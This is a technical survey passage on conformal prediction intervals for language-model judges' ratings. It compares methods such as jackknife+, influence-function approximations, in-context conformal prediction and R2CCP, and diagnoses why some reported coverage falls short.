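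Ye and colleagues' method, Conditional Factuality Control, returns a set of sampled answers that should include at least one correct answer. A separate verifier model scores each answer, with lower scores for better answers, and a prompt's nonconformity score is the lowest score among its correct answers. For the maths problems in GSM8K, the features were a constant, the average verifier score of the sampled answers and the square of that average. The answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

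| Data and target | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 95% | Single | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | Depends on prompt, fitted without the new one | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| | Conditional Factuality Control, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| | Conditional Factuality Control, full sets | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | Single | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
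| | Depends on prompt, fitted without the new one | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 |
| | Conditional Factuality Control, shortened sets | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |
| | Conditional Factuality Control, full sets | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |

A threshold that depends on the prompt clearly helps the worst group. Including the new prompt in the fit made little difference, as expected with so few features. The smallest sets came from a further step that lists each set's answers in the order they were sampled and drops those after the best-rated one. The coverage theorem applies to the full set, so coverage can fall below the target when this step drops the only correct answer, which may explain the 76.2% on TriviaQA. The full sets use a variant with a penalty and a stricter internal target to protect overall coverage for a particular calibration set.

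Even with full sets, coverage in the worst group stayed below the target. For GSM8K, Ye and colleagues measured coverage in five bands of difficulty, but the features had no indicators for those bands, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Picking the worst of several noisy estimates also makes coverage look lower than it is. For TriviaQA, they defined the features using the calibration data, which can break the symmetry between the labelled prompts and the new one.

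Neither of these applications puts an interval around a judge's rating. That would only require |y − ŷ| as the nonconformity score, with features such as task type, text length or how widely the judge spreads its probability over the possible ratings.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler alternative. The method estimates the relevant quantile of the nonconformity score for each prompt, divides the score by this estimate and applies one threshold to the results. In the example with two kinds of summary, dividing by 0.66 for news and by 1.64 for dialogues would make the residuals comparable. Marginal coverage holds even if the estimates are poor, provided they come from separate data. Coverage within each group, however, depends on how accurate they are. Conformalised quantile regression, which researchers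 have tried on judges' scores, similarly relies on estimated quantiles.

### The objection that the sets are too wide

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) compares the kernel method of Gibbs and colleagues with others on image classifiers, using 300 labelled images for calibration and test images from a different distribution. On lightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels, the kernel method's sets contained 548.5 labels on average and included the true label 88.9% of the time. Calibration on labelled images with the same corruption would have reached 89.8% with only 10.7 labels per set. The kernel method was also much slower at test time than the paper's own method.

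The method does offer a stronger guarantee, since it is designed for coverage under many reweightings of the queries at once, not just under the one shift in the test. It therefore has to raise the threshold wherever calibration data are scarce. Correia and Louizos note that it is meant to provide conditional coverage, and Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that more precise conditional guarantees require larger sets.

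This defence does not cover the results on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. There the method's sets contained 109.6 labels and included the true one only 67.7% of the time, while uncorrected split conformal prediction included it 79.6% of the time with sets of 24.4 labels. Correia and Louizos suggest that the kernel did not capture the shift, or that very uneven numbers of images per species disrupted the fit. If the actual shift lies outside the chosen class of shifts, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the larger sets may not improve coverage.

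Both experiments used a general-purpose kernel because it was unclear which class of shifts to choose. A developer who can name two or three large groups of texts doesn't need a kernel, and the extra width can then be very small. It was a hundredth of a point in the example of news and dialogue summaries.

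## Can retraining be approximated, or done in the context window?

The exact formulas do not cover a head that is a small neural network, or a language model fine-tuned on the human ratings. For these models, a developer can estimate how one more text would have changed the trained weights. Alternatively, the developer can use a transformer that takes the labelled texts as part of its input instead of training on them.

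### Estimating the effect of one text

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss. Adding or removing a text shifts that minimum a little, and an influence function estimates the shift from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, which the developer inverts only once.

*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (Abad, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses influence functions to approximate retraining for classifiers. The nonconformity score of a point is its loss under a model fitted without it, so the exact method trains a model for every combination of labelled point, query and candidate label. For a logistic regression with 50 features, 1,000 training points and 100 queries, the exact method took about five days and the approximation less than an hour. In simulations with 600 training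 points, the exact and approximate p-values differed by less than 0.001.

Ridge regression, where the exact answer is known, shows when the approximation breaks down. Removing a text with leverage h from the fit multiplies its residual by 1/(1 − h). The influence function gives 1 + h instead, which is close only when h is small. Abad and colleagues prefer to estimate the change in the loss without first estimating the change in the weights. For squared error, this multiplies the residual by √(1 + 2h).

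| Leverage | Exact factor | Estimate through the weights | Estimate through the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 1.90 | 1.67 |

Both estimates are too small, which makes the labelled residuals too small and the intervals too narrow. This hardly matters at a leverage of 0.1, but a head with thousands of features and a few hundred ratings can easily have leverages above 0.5 unless its penalty is strong. Abad and colleagues likewise found that more training data and stronger regularization both reduce the error. Their conjecture that the direct estimate is always at least as accurate as the other held in their simulations with logistic regression, but it fails for squared error.

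Using the conjecture and some smoothness assumptions, they prove that the error in the scores shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but not that coverage reaches the target at any particular n.

For squared error, the mistake comes from using the curvature of the loss over all the texts, including the one being removed. A Newton step uses the curvature over only the remaining texts and gives exactly 1/(1 − h). The new inverse can be computed from the old one with the Sherman–Morrison formula, so the improvement takes almost no extra computation.

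### The ridge formula for neural networks

Tailor and colleagues use the same kind of step for neural networks that predict a number. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network once on all n labelled points.
2. For each point, compute φᵢ, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights.
3. Treat the network as linear near the trained weights, so that a small change Δ in the weights changes the prediction for point i by φᵢᵀΔ.
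4. Use φᵢ in place of the feature vector xᵢ in the ridge formula, and the network's own outputs as the predictions.

Every residual is then a linear function of the candidate label, so sorting the changepoints gives the interval without a grid. Gauss–Newton refers to the matrix Σφᵢφᵢᵀ plus the penalty, which approximates the Hessian by leaving out the network's second derivatives.

The experiments used standard regression datasets, networks with 50 units per layer and studentised residuals. The split method used half the training data for calibration. The table gives average interval widths for a 90% coverage target, with measured coverage in brackets.

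| Dataset | Points | Split | Gauss–Newton | Split and refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 2.55 (89.6%) | 1.59 (87.4%) | 1.99 (89.4%) |
| Boston | 506 | 10.6 (89.6%) | 9.2 (90.6%) | 13.1 (90.1%) |
| Energy | 768 | 1.94 (89.4%) | 1.46 (88.3%) | 1.75 (90.5%) |
| Bike | 10,886 | 131 (90.3%) | 99 (89.4%) | 128 (90.0%) |
| Protein | 45,730 | 13.0 (89.8%) | 10.2 (87.5%) | 12.7 (89.8%) |
| Facebook | 81,311 | 16.4 (90.0%) | 18.4 (90.5%) | 21.5 (90.1%) |

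On the yacht data, the Gauss–Newton intervals were 38% narrower than the split ones, but they also covered fewer labels. Tailor and colleagues also ran the method with a 95% target, and interpolating between the two targets gives estimated widths of about 1.9 for yacht and 11.5 for protein at the split method's coverage. At equal coverage, the intervals are therefore about 24% narrower for yacht, rather than 38%, and about 12% narrower for protein, rather than 21%. These gains are still substantial, especially on the small dataset, where giving up half the labels hurts the network most.

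The coverage shortfall on the yacht dataset is small enough to pass their check for chance variation, but the shortfall on the protein dataset is not, because coverage should be very close to 90% with tens of thousands of points.

The guarantee fails because the method no longer treats all n + 1 points alike, even when the candidate is the true label. The weights were trained on the labelled points, but the query's effect on them is only estimated linearly. If training fits the labelled points more closely than the linear formula implies, their residuals are too small compared with the query's, and the method rejects the true label too often. This seems to have happened on the protein data. The error can also go the other way, as on the Facebook data, where the intervals contained the true label slightly too often and were wider than the split conformal intervals.

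### Restoring the guarantee by refining

The variant in the last column of the table does keep the guarantee. It trains the network on half the data, computes gradients for the other half, and runs exact full conformal ridge regression on those gradients. The training half only defines the features, so the network serves as the frozen model. The drawback is that the data must be split. On yacht, energy and protein the variant still beat ordinary split conformal prediction, but on Boston and Facebook its intervals were over 20% wider.

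A frozen language model mostly avoids this drawback. If its pretraining data did not include the rated texts, a ridge head on its hidden states is already a refined model of this kind, and all the ratings can be used in the second stage.

Tailor and colleagues also use the gradients in a way that takes less computation. They divide each split conformal residual by √(1 + g), where g comes from the ridge formula with gradients as features. This widens the interval for queries unlike the training data and preserves the guarantee. It reduced the average width from 2.55 to 2.27 on the yacht dataset and from 13.0 to 12.4 on the protein dataset.

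### Why large networks need a further shortcut

The Gauss–Newton matrix has a row and a column for every weight, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The yacht network has 401 weights, so the inversion takes about 64 million multiply-adds. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would take about 3 × 10²⁹, roughly the same as 10¹⁷ forward passes on a 500-token text.

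Tailor and colleagues therefore suggest two approximations for large networks. The factored approximation treats layers as independent and replaces each layer's matrix with a product of two smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices replace one with nearly 17 million rows. The last-layer approximation keeps only the final layer's weights. If that layer is linear, the gradient with respect to its weights is the hidden state, and the method becomes a ridge head.

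With few labels, the kernel form of ridge regression would avoid the large inversion, because 500 ratings need only a 500-by-500 matrix of dot products between gradients. But each gradient has 7 billion entries, so storing all 500 takes about 7 terabytes at two bytes per number. Every new query also needs a backward pass as well as a forward one.

The last-layer approximation gave smaller regions than split conformal prediction when a deep network, VGG-19, predicted the four coordinates of a box around a pet's face in 3,686 photographs. With a 90% target, split conformal regions had an average volume of 1.17 (in hundredths) and covered 91.8% of the boxes. The Gauss–Newton regions had about half that volume, 0.61, and covered 94.1%. The refined variant had a volume of 0.47 and covered 91.3%. Because the regions have four dimensions, the refined variant's 60% reduction in volume from split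 conformal corresponds to intervals about 20% shorter in each coordinate.

### Leaving one text out

The jackknife+ avoids candidate labels altogether. It fits the model n times, each time without one labelled text, and these fits serve every query.

1. For each labelled text i, fit the model on the other n − 1 texts.
2. Record the residual Rᵢ of the omitted text and the prediction ŷ₍ᵢ₎ that the same model gives for the query.
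3. The upper end of the interval is the k-th smallest of the values ŷ₍ᵢ₎ + Rᵢ, and the lower end is the k-th largest of the values ŷ₍ᵢ₎ − Rᵢ, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.

Unlike the ordinary jackknife, the jackknife+ pairs each residual with the prediction of the model that produced it. If leaving out one text changes the predictions a lot, the interval widens. In the example with labels 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean without the 2 is 3⅓ and its residual is 1⅓, which gives an upper end of 4⅔. Leaving out the 4 gives a lower end of 1⅓ in the same way. The interval from 1⅓ to 4⅔ is the same as the full conformal interval, though the two methods don't agree in general.

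The guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α. The factor of 2 comes from comparing the residuals of every pair among the n + 1 points, using a model fitted without either point. If the interval misses the true label, the new point has the larger residual in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

Suppose that s points win that often. Among themselves they play s(s − 1)/2 comparisons, so at least one of them wins no more than (s − 1)/2 of these, and it can win at most n + 1 − s against everyone else. Therefore

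(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ (s − 1)/2 + n + 1 − s,

which gives s < 2α(n + 1). The new point is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the interval misses with probability below 2α.

A related method, the jackknife-minmax, guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. Its intervals are wider because they span the lowest to the highest of the n predictions for the query, extended at both ends by the k-th smallest residual.

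For 500 ratings, the jackknife+ needs 500 fits, however many queries there are. Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, reduce this to one fit. They fit the model on all the ratings, then use a Newton step to estimate how leaving out each rating would change the fit. The step is exact for ridge regression, so the approximation is most useful for other smooth losses and penalties.

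With 100 labels and 50 to 200 features, the approximation barely changed the results. The table shows averages for a penalty strength of 0.1 and α = 0.1.

| Features | Method | Refits: width (coverage) | Newton step: width (coverage) | Seconds, refits | Seconds, Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Jackknife+ | 4.14 (87.2%) | 4.14 (87.2%) | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 200 | Jackknife+ | 4.66 (88.9%) | 4.67 (89.0%) | 0.354 | 0.044 |
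| 50 | Jackknife-minmax | 4.93 (92.6%) | 4.93 (92.6%) | 0.094 | 0.004 |
| 200 | Jackknife-minmax | 5.39 (93.7%) | 5.40 (93.7%) | 0.388 | 0.047 |

The jackknife+'s coverage was much closer to 90% than to the guaranteed 80%. A 90% guarantee requires setting α to 0.05 or using the minmax version, and either choice will usually give coverage above 90%.

Cong and Liu prove that, as the numbers of labels and features grow in proportion, the ends of the approximate intervals converge to those of the exact ones. Coverage is then at least 1 − 2α for the jackknife+ and 1 − α for the minmax version, minus a term that tends to zero. Earlier theory bounded the Newton step's error only for the omitted points. Computing an interval also requires the Newton step's prediction for a new query, and most of their proof is about that prediction. They assume normally distributed features, a smooth convex loss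 and a penalty that includes a ridge term. Hidden states are not normally distributed, so the proof doesn't apply to a head on a language model.

They also show that, for a linear model with independent features and a ridge penalty, full conformal prediction and both jackknife methods give the same interval in the limit. Their introduction also lists split conformal prediction, but the theorem does not include it. When the number of features grows with the number of labels, split conformal intervals stay wider than the others, however large the dataset is.

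### Error bounds that keep the full guarantee

An approximation can keep the 1 − α guarantee if its error has a known bound. Suppose a candidate's estimated residual is 0.50, a labelled text's is 0.47, and neither estimate is off by more than 0.02. The labelled text's true residual could then be larger than the candidate's, so the approximation counts it as larger, which makes the candidate easier to keep. The approximation therefore keeps every candidate that full conformal prediction would keep, and perhaps a few more, so coverage cannot fall below 1 − α.

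*Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) develops this idea for kernel regression with smooth convex losses. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the set of functions that kernel regression can fit. The ridge formula already covers squared error. Their method adds losses such as the log-cosh, which behaves like squared error for small residuals and like absolute error for large ones, so a single unusual rating affects the fit less than it would under squared error.

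Counting the doubtful comparisons against the candidate instead gives a smaller set that lies inside the full conformal set. The approximation can exceed the full conformal set's width by at most the difference in width between the larger and smaller approximate sets. This bound is available even though nobody can compute the full conformal set.

The simplest bound uses stability, which limits how far changing one label can move a penalized fit. For the log-cosh loss with its scale set to 1, and a kernel whose values don't exceed 1, the approximation adds at most 8/(λ(n + 1)) to the interval's width, where n is the number of ratings and λ is the weight of the penalty added to the average loss. With 500 ratings, that is 0.16 rating points when λ = 0.1 and 1.6 points when λ = 0.01. Since 1.6 points is 40% of a scale from 1 to 5, the bound is useful only with a strong penalty.

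Razafindrakoto and colleagues tighten the approximation with an influence function. They fit the model with the query included under a placeholder label, then estimate the effect of changing that label. For squared error this estimate is exact, because ridge predictions are linear in every label. For the other losses the extra width shrinks like 1/(λ³n²), so with a fixed penalty, doubling the number of labels cuts it by about three quarters instead of half. If the penalty shrinks as fast as 1/√n or faster, the advantage disappears.

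In 100 repetitions of a simulation with 200 points, a log-cosh loss and a 90% coverage target, all the methods had coverage of about 90%. The influence-function version gave the shortest intervals on average, while split conformal intervals were among the longest and varied the most. The influence-function version needs only one fit per query, however many candidate labels there are. It took about 1.4 times as long as a single fit of the model to the 200 points and the query.

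The theory assumes that the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so Razafindrakoto and colleagues suggest choosing it on a separate part of the data, which brings back some of the loss from splitting. Their bounds also require a convex problem, so they don't extend to the networks that Tailor and colleagues studied.

### Putting the labels in the context window

Some transformers can learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This in-context learning is another way to avoid refitting the model for each candidate label. The transformer takes as input the n labelled examples and the query with a candidate label, and its forward pass returns predictions for all n + 1 points. The developer computes the residuals and ranks them as usual, then repeats the pass for the next candidate.

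Huang and colleagues tested this on synthetic linear regression. They trained a simplified transformer on randomly generated tasks, hiding the last label in each, and then tried a grid of candidate labels in its place. As the number of examples grew, coverage approached the 90% target, much as it did for full conformal ridge regression. Split conformal coverage varied more when there were few examples.

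With 50 examples, the in-context method took 0.31 seconds and full conformal ridge regression took 0.41. This is weak evidence that avoiding refits saves time, because split conformal ridge regression took 0.40 seconds with only one fit. Most of the time for full conformal therefore cannot have gone into refitting. The exact ridge formula would remove the refits anyway. In-context fitting is more useful for models that have no such formula.

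Deng, Park and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*. A receiver has to decide which of four symbols a radio signal carries, after seeing 19 labelled examples from the same device. The researchers ran four copies of a six-layer transformer in parallel, one for each candidate symbol. The table gives the running time for one query.

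| Method | Split | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Network adapted to each task by gradient steps | 15.5 ms | 59.2 ms |
| Transformer that reads the examples | 2.8 ms | 2.9 ms |

The full method took almost four times as long as the split method with retraining, but only about 3% longer in context. The split method had to divide the 19 examples into 10 for fitting and 9 for calibration, the minimum for a 90% target, and its prediction sets were larger.

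Deng and colleagues reduced the sets further by training the transformer to produce small ones. The size of a set jumps as labels enter or leave it, so they trained on a smooth approximation of the size that gradient descent can handle. This cut the average size by 7%, to 1.22 symbols. In a second test, with pairs of image classes, the reduction was about 6%. They leave regression, which includes rating texts, to future work.

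### Why the order of the examples matters

Full conformal prediction requires a symmetric fit, meaning one that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Here the fitting happens in the forward pass. Deng and colleagues make it symmetric with an attention mask, a table that specifies which other parts of the input each token can use. Every labelled example, including the query with its candidate label, can attend to all the others. The model predicts the label of each point at a separate token, which can attend to the examples and itself but not to the other prediction tokens.

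Attention computes a weighted average over the tokens that a given token can attend to. If the input has no position numbers, the weights depend only on content, so reordering the terms doesn't change the average. Reordering the examples therefore only reorders the residuals, so the fit is symmetric and the coverage guarantee holds.

This argument doesn't require the transformer to be accurate. A transformer with random weights would still give 90% coverage, though with very wide intervals, as long as its weights don't depend on the labelled examples. In a milder case, Huang and colleagues changed the range of the inputs or the size of the coefficients after pretraining. Coverage stayed near the target, even though the transformer's results moved away from those of ridge regression.

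Ordinary language models are not symmetric, because their input positions are numbered and most use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Suppose a developer lists 20 rated summaries, puts the query last, and records the model's prediction of each rating just before that rating appears. The model predicts the first rating without any examples and the query's rating after 20. If the examples help, the query's residual will tend to be smaller than the others, so the intervals will be too wide. The candidate label also comes after everything else, so it cannot change any of the other predictions, and nothing is refitted. If the query comes first instead, its residual will tend to be too large and coverage will fall short.

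The coverage error depends on how strongly position affects accuracy. Suppose residuals are normally distributed. If the query's position makes its residual typically 20% larger than the others, coverage falls from 90% to about 83%. If its position makes the residual typically 20% smaller, coverage rises to about 96%.

### Whether shuffling restores coverage

As with other fits that depend on order, shuffling all n + 1 points restores the guarantee, because the query is then equally likely to be in any position. Shuffling only the labelled summaries does not help, because the query is still always last.

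Shuffling removes the bias on average, but the same query can still get a different interval each time. Predictions are worse for a query near the start than for one near the end, and the same threshold applies to both, so coverage is below 90% for some positions and above it for others. Averaging each text's residual over several random orders reduces this noise and keeps the guarantee, but the computation grows with the number of orders. Running several orders and choosing the shortest interval would break the guarantee.

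An order-independent mask is the cleaner solution for a model built around it. Imposing one on an existing language model is riskier, because a model trained with causal attention may predict badly without it. In that case, the intervals would keep their coverage but be too wide to use. For such models, Huang and colleagues instead suggest extending Barber and colleagues' theory for asymmetric fitting.

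A separate danger is that the model may copy a text's rating if it can attend to that rating while predicting it. The prediction set is then the whole scale. The training objective of Deng and colleagues discourages copying by penalizing large sets. An ordinary language model has had no such training, but causal attention prevents copying because the model predicts each rating before reaching it.

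The computation is also less favourable than in these small experiments. With 20 rated summaries of 500 tokens each, every candidate rating requires a pass over about 10,500 tokens. Five candidates therefore require 52,500 tokens per query, about 105 times as many as a ridge head needs. Predicting each text from a prompt that leaves out its own rating would take 101 passes, or about 2,100 times as many tokens as the ridge head. Developers usually save computation by processing a long list of examples once and reusing the result for every query. Here the query is placed at a random position, so the results for everything after it, half the list on average, cannot be reused.

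Neither group tested a language model that reads text, so it remains unknown whether in-context predictions of human ratings would be good enough to justify this much computation.

### Tabular foundation models as heads

It may be more practical to have a language model turn each text into features, then put those features in the context window of a second transformer. Tabular foundation models are transformers that predict one column of a table from the others, using labelled rows as context. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) used two recent versions of one such model, TabPFN, which made predictions in a single forward pass and took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit a conventional model. Such a transformer could serve as a nonlinear head without any training on the ratings.

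Most of the computation then happens at prediction time. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that every prediction requires a pass over the whole context, and that the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. This is manageable for 500 ratings. Rows in a table have no natural order, so a model that gives them no position numbers also avoids the problem of order.

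Models such as TabPFN still need calibration. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared several kinds of prediction region built on TabPFN. Across nine examples, regions of highest predicted density covered between 88.2% and 94.5% of labels, while the conformal methods covered between 94.6% and 95.6%. The conformal methods differed much more in length, with averages ranging from 1.9 to 22.1 on one example. One of them, conformalised quantile regression, normally calibrates on held-out labels, so its results are only weak evidence about full conformal prediction in context.

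With 500 ratings and 1,000 queries, full conformal prediction with a tabular model would take one forward pass for each of the 13,000 refits counted earlier, and the model could copy the labels in its context. Leaving out each row in turn would prevent copying but would take about 6.5 million passes. The jackknife+ needs only 500 passes. Each pass omits one rated text and predicts its rating along with those of all 1,000 queries, so no label is in the context when the model predicts it. With α = 0.05, the jackknife+ guarantees at least 90% coverage.

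## How well have intervals on language-model judges' scores worked?

Sheng and colleagues tested nine split conformal methods on ratings from three language-model judges. On summaries, the best methods' intervals contained the human rating about 90% of the time. On reasoning tasks, one method's intervals missed the human rating about a quarter of the time, even though split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average, no matter how few labels there are.

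### From rating tokens to an interval

The pipeline treats the judge as a frozen model and fits a small head on its output.

1. Prompt the judge with the text, the criterion and instructions for evaluating it. The judge writes a response that contains a rating from 1 to 5.
2. Find the token that states the rating, and record the log-probability of each rating from 1 to 5 at that position. Tokens with the same meaning, such as "2" and "two", count together.
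3. On labelled texts, fit a regression that predicts the human rating from these five numbers.
4. Calibrate the regression on labelled texts, then return an interval for each new text.

The five numbers hold more information than the rating alone. In one example, the judge rated the same summary 5 on one run and 4 on another, but the intervals were almost identical (4.61 to 5 and 4.63 to 5).

The judges were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, chosen partly because their token probabilities are available. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current models, which might give intervals of quite different widths. But in a side test on SummEval, the larger GPT-4o gave intervals about as wide as GPT-4o mini's.

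Besides SummEval, Sheng and colleagues used DialSumm, a set of 1,400 dialogue summaries that three people each rated on the same four criteria. For reasoning, they used four sets of about 200 answers each from the ROSCOE collection, with human ratings of overall quality from 1 to 5. The questions come from CosmosQA (everyday situations), DROP (reading comprehension), e-SNLI (whether one sentence supports another) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The main prompt format was G-Eval. For reasoning they also used SocREval, which has the judge answer the question itself before rating the given answer.

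The results are averages over 30 random splits of each dataset into two halves, one for fitting and calibration and one for testing. The target coverage was 90%.

### Conformalised quantile regression and its competitors

For the summaries, statistical tests showed that the spread of a regression's errors depends strongly on the logits, so a constant width suits these ratings poorly. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR), which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2019, lets the width vary. Instead of an average rating, it predicts two percentiles for each text, the 5th and the 95th for a 90% target. These are only estimates, so the method calibrates them with the nonconformity score

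max(lower percentile − y, y − upper percentile).

The score is positive if the human rating y lies outside the two percentiles and negative if it lies between them. The threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k as before. The interval runs from the lower percentile minus q to the upper percentile plus q.

Suppose the regression predicts percentiles of 2.9 and 4.3 for one summary and 1.8 and 4.6 for another. Calibration subtracts q from each lower percentile and adds it to each upper one, so if q is 0.2, the intervals are 2.7 to 4.5 and 1.6 to 4.8. If the original percentiles are too far apart, q is negative and both intervals shrink. The guarantee is only marginal, unlike that of Gibbs and colleagues' query-dependent thresholds.

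The other methods set the interval in different ways.

| Method | How it sets the interval |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric CQR | Calibrates the two ends separately |
| CHR | Estimates a histogram of likely ratings and takes the shortest run of bins that holds enough probability |
| LVD | Computes the threshold mainly from labelled texts similar to the new one |
| Boosted CQR, boosted LCP | Train a correction that shortens the intervals of a simpler conformal method |
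| R2CCP | Estimates a probability density over the scale and keeps the ratings where it is high enough |
| Ordinal APS, ordinal risk control | Start at the judge's most probable rating and add neighbours until the total probability reaches a threshold |

Guha, Natarajan and colleagues designed R2CCP for labels whose distribution is skewed or has several peaks (*Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification*, 2024). Its prediction set can have gaps, so Sheng and colleagues filled them in to get a single interval, which cannot lower coverage.

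### Coverage and width

The table gives average interval widths for GPT-4o mini, with coverage in brackets. The scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points long. The first two columns are SummEval criteria, and the last two are reasoning sets with the SocREval prompt.

| Method | Consistency | Coherence | CosmosQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 1.15 (94.2%) | 2.87 (93.2%) | 3.53 (95.3%) | 3.04 (96.6%) |
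| Asymmetric CQR | 1.25 (95.0%) | 2.91 (93.8%) | 3.90 (98.7%) | 2.87 (96.7%) |
| CHR | 0.67 (89.0%) | 2.41 (83.0%) | 2.54 (73.1%) | 1.36 (72.2%) |
| LVD | 1.01 (92.4%) | 2.73 (89.8%) | 3.10 (84.0%) | 2.17 (86.2%) |
| Boosted CQR | 1.01 (87.8%) | 2.73 (87.8%) | 3.15 (80.1%) | 1.82 (80.3%) |
| Boosted LCP | 0.76 (89.2%) | 2.67 (87.3%) | 3.60 (83.9%) | 1.88 (81.2%) |
| R2CCP | 0.69 (90.9%) | 2.62 (89.6%) | 2.96 (85.9%) | 1.75 (84.0%) |

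R2CCP did best on summaries. Its coverage was between 89.2% and 90.9% for every judge and criterion in SummEval and DialSumm, usually with some of the narrowest intervals. It also came close to the target when a vision model rated how well images matched their prompts, covering 88.4% or 89.7% of ratings depending on the prompt format. On CosmosQA, no method was both valid and useful. CQR reached the target only with intervals that covered most of the scale, and CHR's shorter intervals missed more than a quarter of the ratings.

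GPT-4o mini's own consistency ratings were off by 1.07 points on average, so the narrow intervals for consistency do not show that the judge is accurate. The head corrected the ratings by learning which ones people tend to give, and it could have learned much of that without the judge. Comparing these intervals with ones computed from the human ratings alone would show how much the judge contributes, but Sheng and colleagues do not report any.

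The two ordinal methods have no fitted head and use the judge's token probabilities directly. With GPT-4o mini, ordinal APS covered only 13.7% of the fluency ratings. This is probably because the judge put almost all its probability on ratings about two points too low, so the set's total probability reached the threshold before the set included the human rating.

### Too few labels, or faulty calibration?

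Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage was low on the reasoning sets because they are small. They also found that R2CCP's average coverage rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew. But when split conformal prediction is implemented correctly, a small calibration set makes coverage more variable without lowering its average. Dependence between items can't explain the shortfall either, because randomly splitting a fixed dataset makes the calibration and test items exchangeable. The shortfall is also too large to be chance. If coverage varies by about 8 points between splits, as R2CCP's did, an average over 30 splits has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which puts CHR's 73.1% on CosmosQA more than ten standard errors below the target.

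Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, obtained valid coverage after calibrating on 120 SummEval summaries, about as few labels as the roughly 100 in each reasoning set. They built a set of whole-number ratings around the judge's own rating, using the plain absolute residual and the correct rank k. Coverage was at least 92.8% for all 16 combinations of four judges and four criteria, above the target because of ties.

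For R2CCP, the most likely cause is a missing correction for sample size. The method's software package, *R2CCP* (Guha), sets aside 20% of the supplied data for calibration by default. Sheng and colleagues report using the default settings apart from the number of training passes, so of 100 labelled items, 80 would go to fitting and 20 to calibration. With the correction, the threshold is the 19th of the 20 scores, which gives average coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Without it, the threshold is the plain 90th percentile, the 18th score, which gives 18/21, or 85.7%.

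The table compares these predictions, for 100 test items, with R2CCP's results averaged over the three judges and four reasoning sets.

| Case | Average coverage | Standard deviation between splits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 calibration labels, correct rank | 90.1% | 4.2 points |
| 20 calibration labels, correct rank | 90.5% | 6.9 points |
| 20 calibration labels, plain percentile | 85.7% | 8.2 points |
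| Reported, SocREval prompt | 85.8% | 8.3 points |
| Reported, G-Eval prompt | 87.0% | 7.3 points |

The variation between splits clearly indicates about 20 calibration labels rather than 100, and the averages suggest that the plain percentile was used instead of the correct rank. The evidence from SummEval is weaker. With 160 calibration labels, the correct rank gives 90.1% coverage and the plain percentile gives 89.4%. The reported average of 90.1% matches the correct rank, but filling in the gaps in R2CCP's sets may have raised the plain percentile's coverage to that level. A missing correction is therefore plausible but unproven.

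Sheng and colleagues' formula for LVD has a similar omission. It divides all the weight among the calibration texts and gives none to the new text, whereas the ordinary rule counts the new text by using n + 1.

A missing correction cannot explain the results for CHR, because it would lower coverage to 73% only if the calibration set had about three labels. CHR's coverage also fell short on SummEval, where each half has 800 items. Fitting and calibrating on the same items would produce this pattern, since a neural network trained for 1,000 passes can memorize 100 items more easily than 800. The boosted methods show a milder version. But Sheng and colleagues do not say how they divided each half between fitting and calibration, so the cause is uncertain.

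Ties are a less worrying explanation for CQR's excess coverage on the reasoning sets. They occur because CQR's regression uses decision trees, which predict the same percentiles for many texts, and because the labels are whole numbers.

A developer can use the same test to check their own code. If average coverage over many random splits of one labelled dataset is clearly below 90%, the code has an error, whatever the judge or the number of labels.

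Full conformal prediction would use all 100 labels for both fitting and calibration. With a linear head on five logits, fitting on 100 labels instead of 80 narrows the intervals by less than 1%, according to the earlier width formula. The main gain would be that coverage varies less from one set of labels to another. Its standard deviation is about 6.3 percentage points with 20 calibration labels and 3.0 with 100, and the full method should come close to 3.0 if the head is stable.

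### Rounding to valid ratings

An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole-number rating, 3. Sheng and colleagues move each end of an interval to a valid rating, a step they call boundary adjustment. Moving an end inward to the next valid rating, as in the first section's example, leaves coverage unchanged. Moving it outward adds a rating, which may raise coverage but cannot lower it. In the main experiments, they moved each end to the closest valid rating, which turns 2.2 to 3.9 into 2 to 4.

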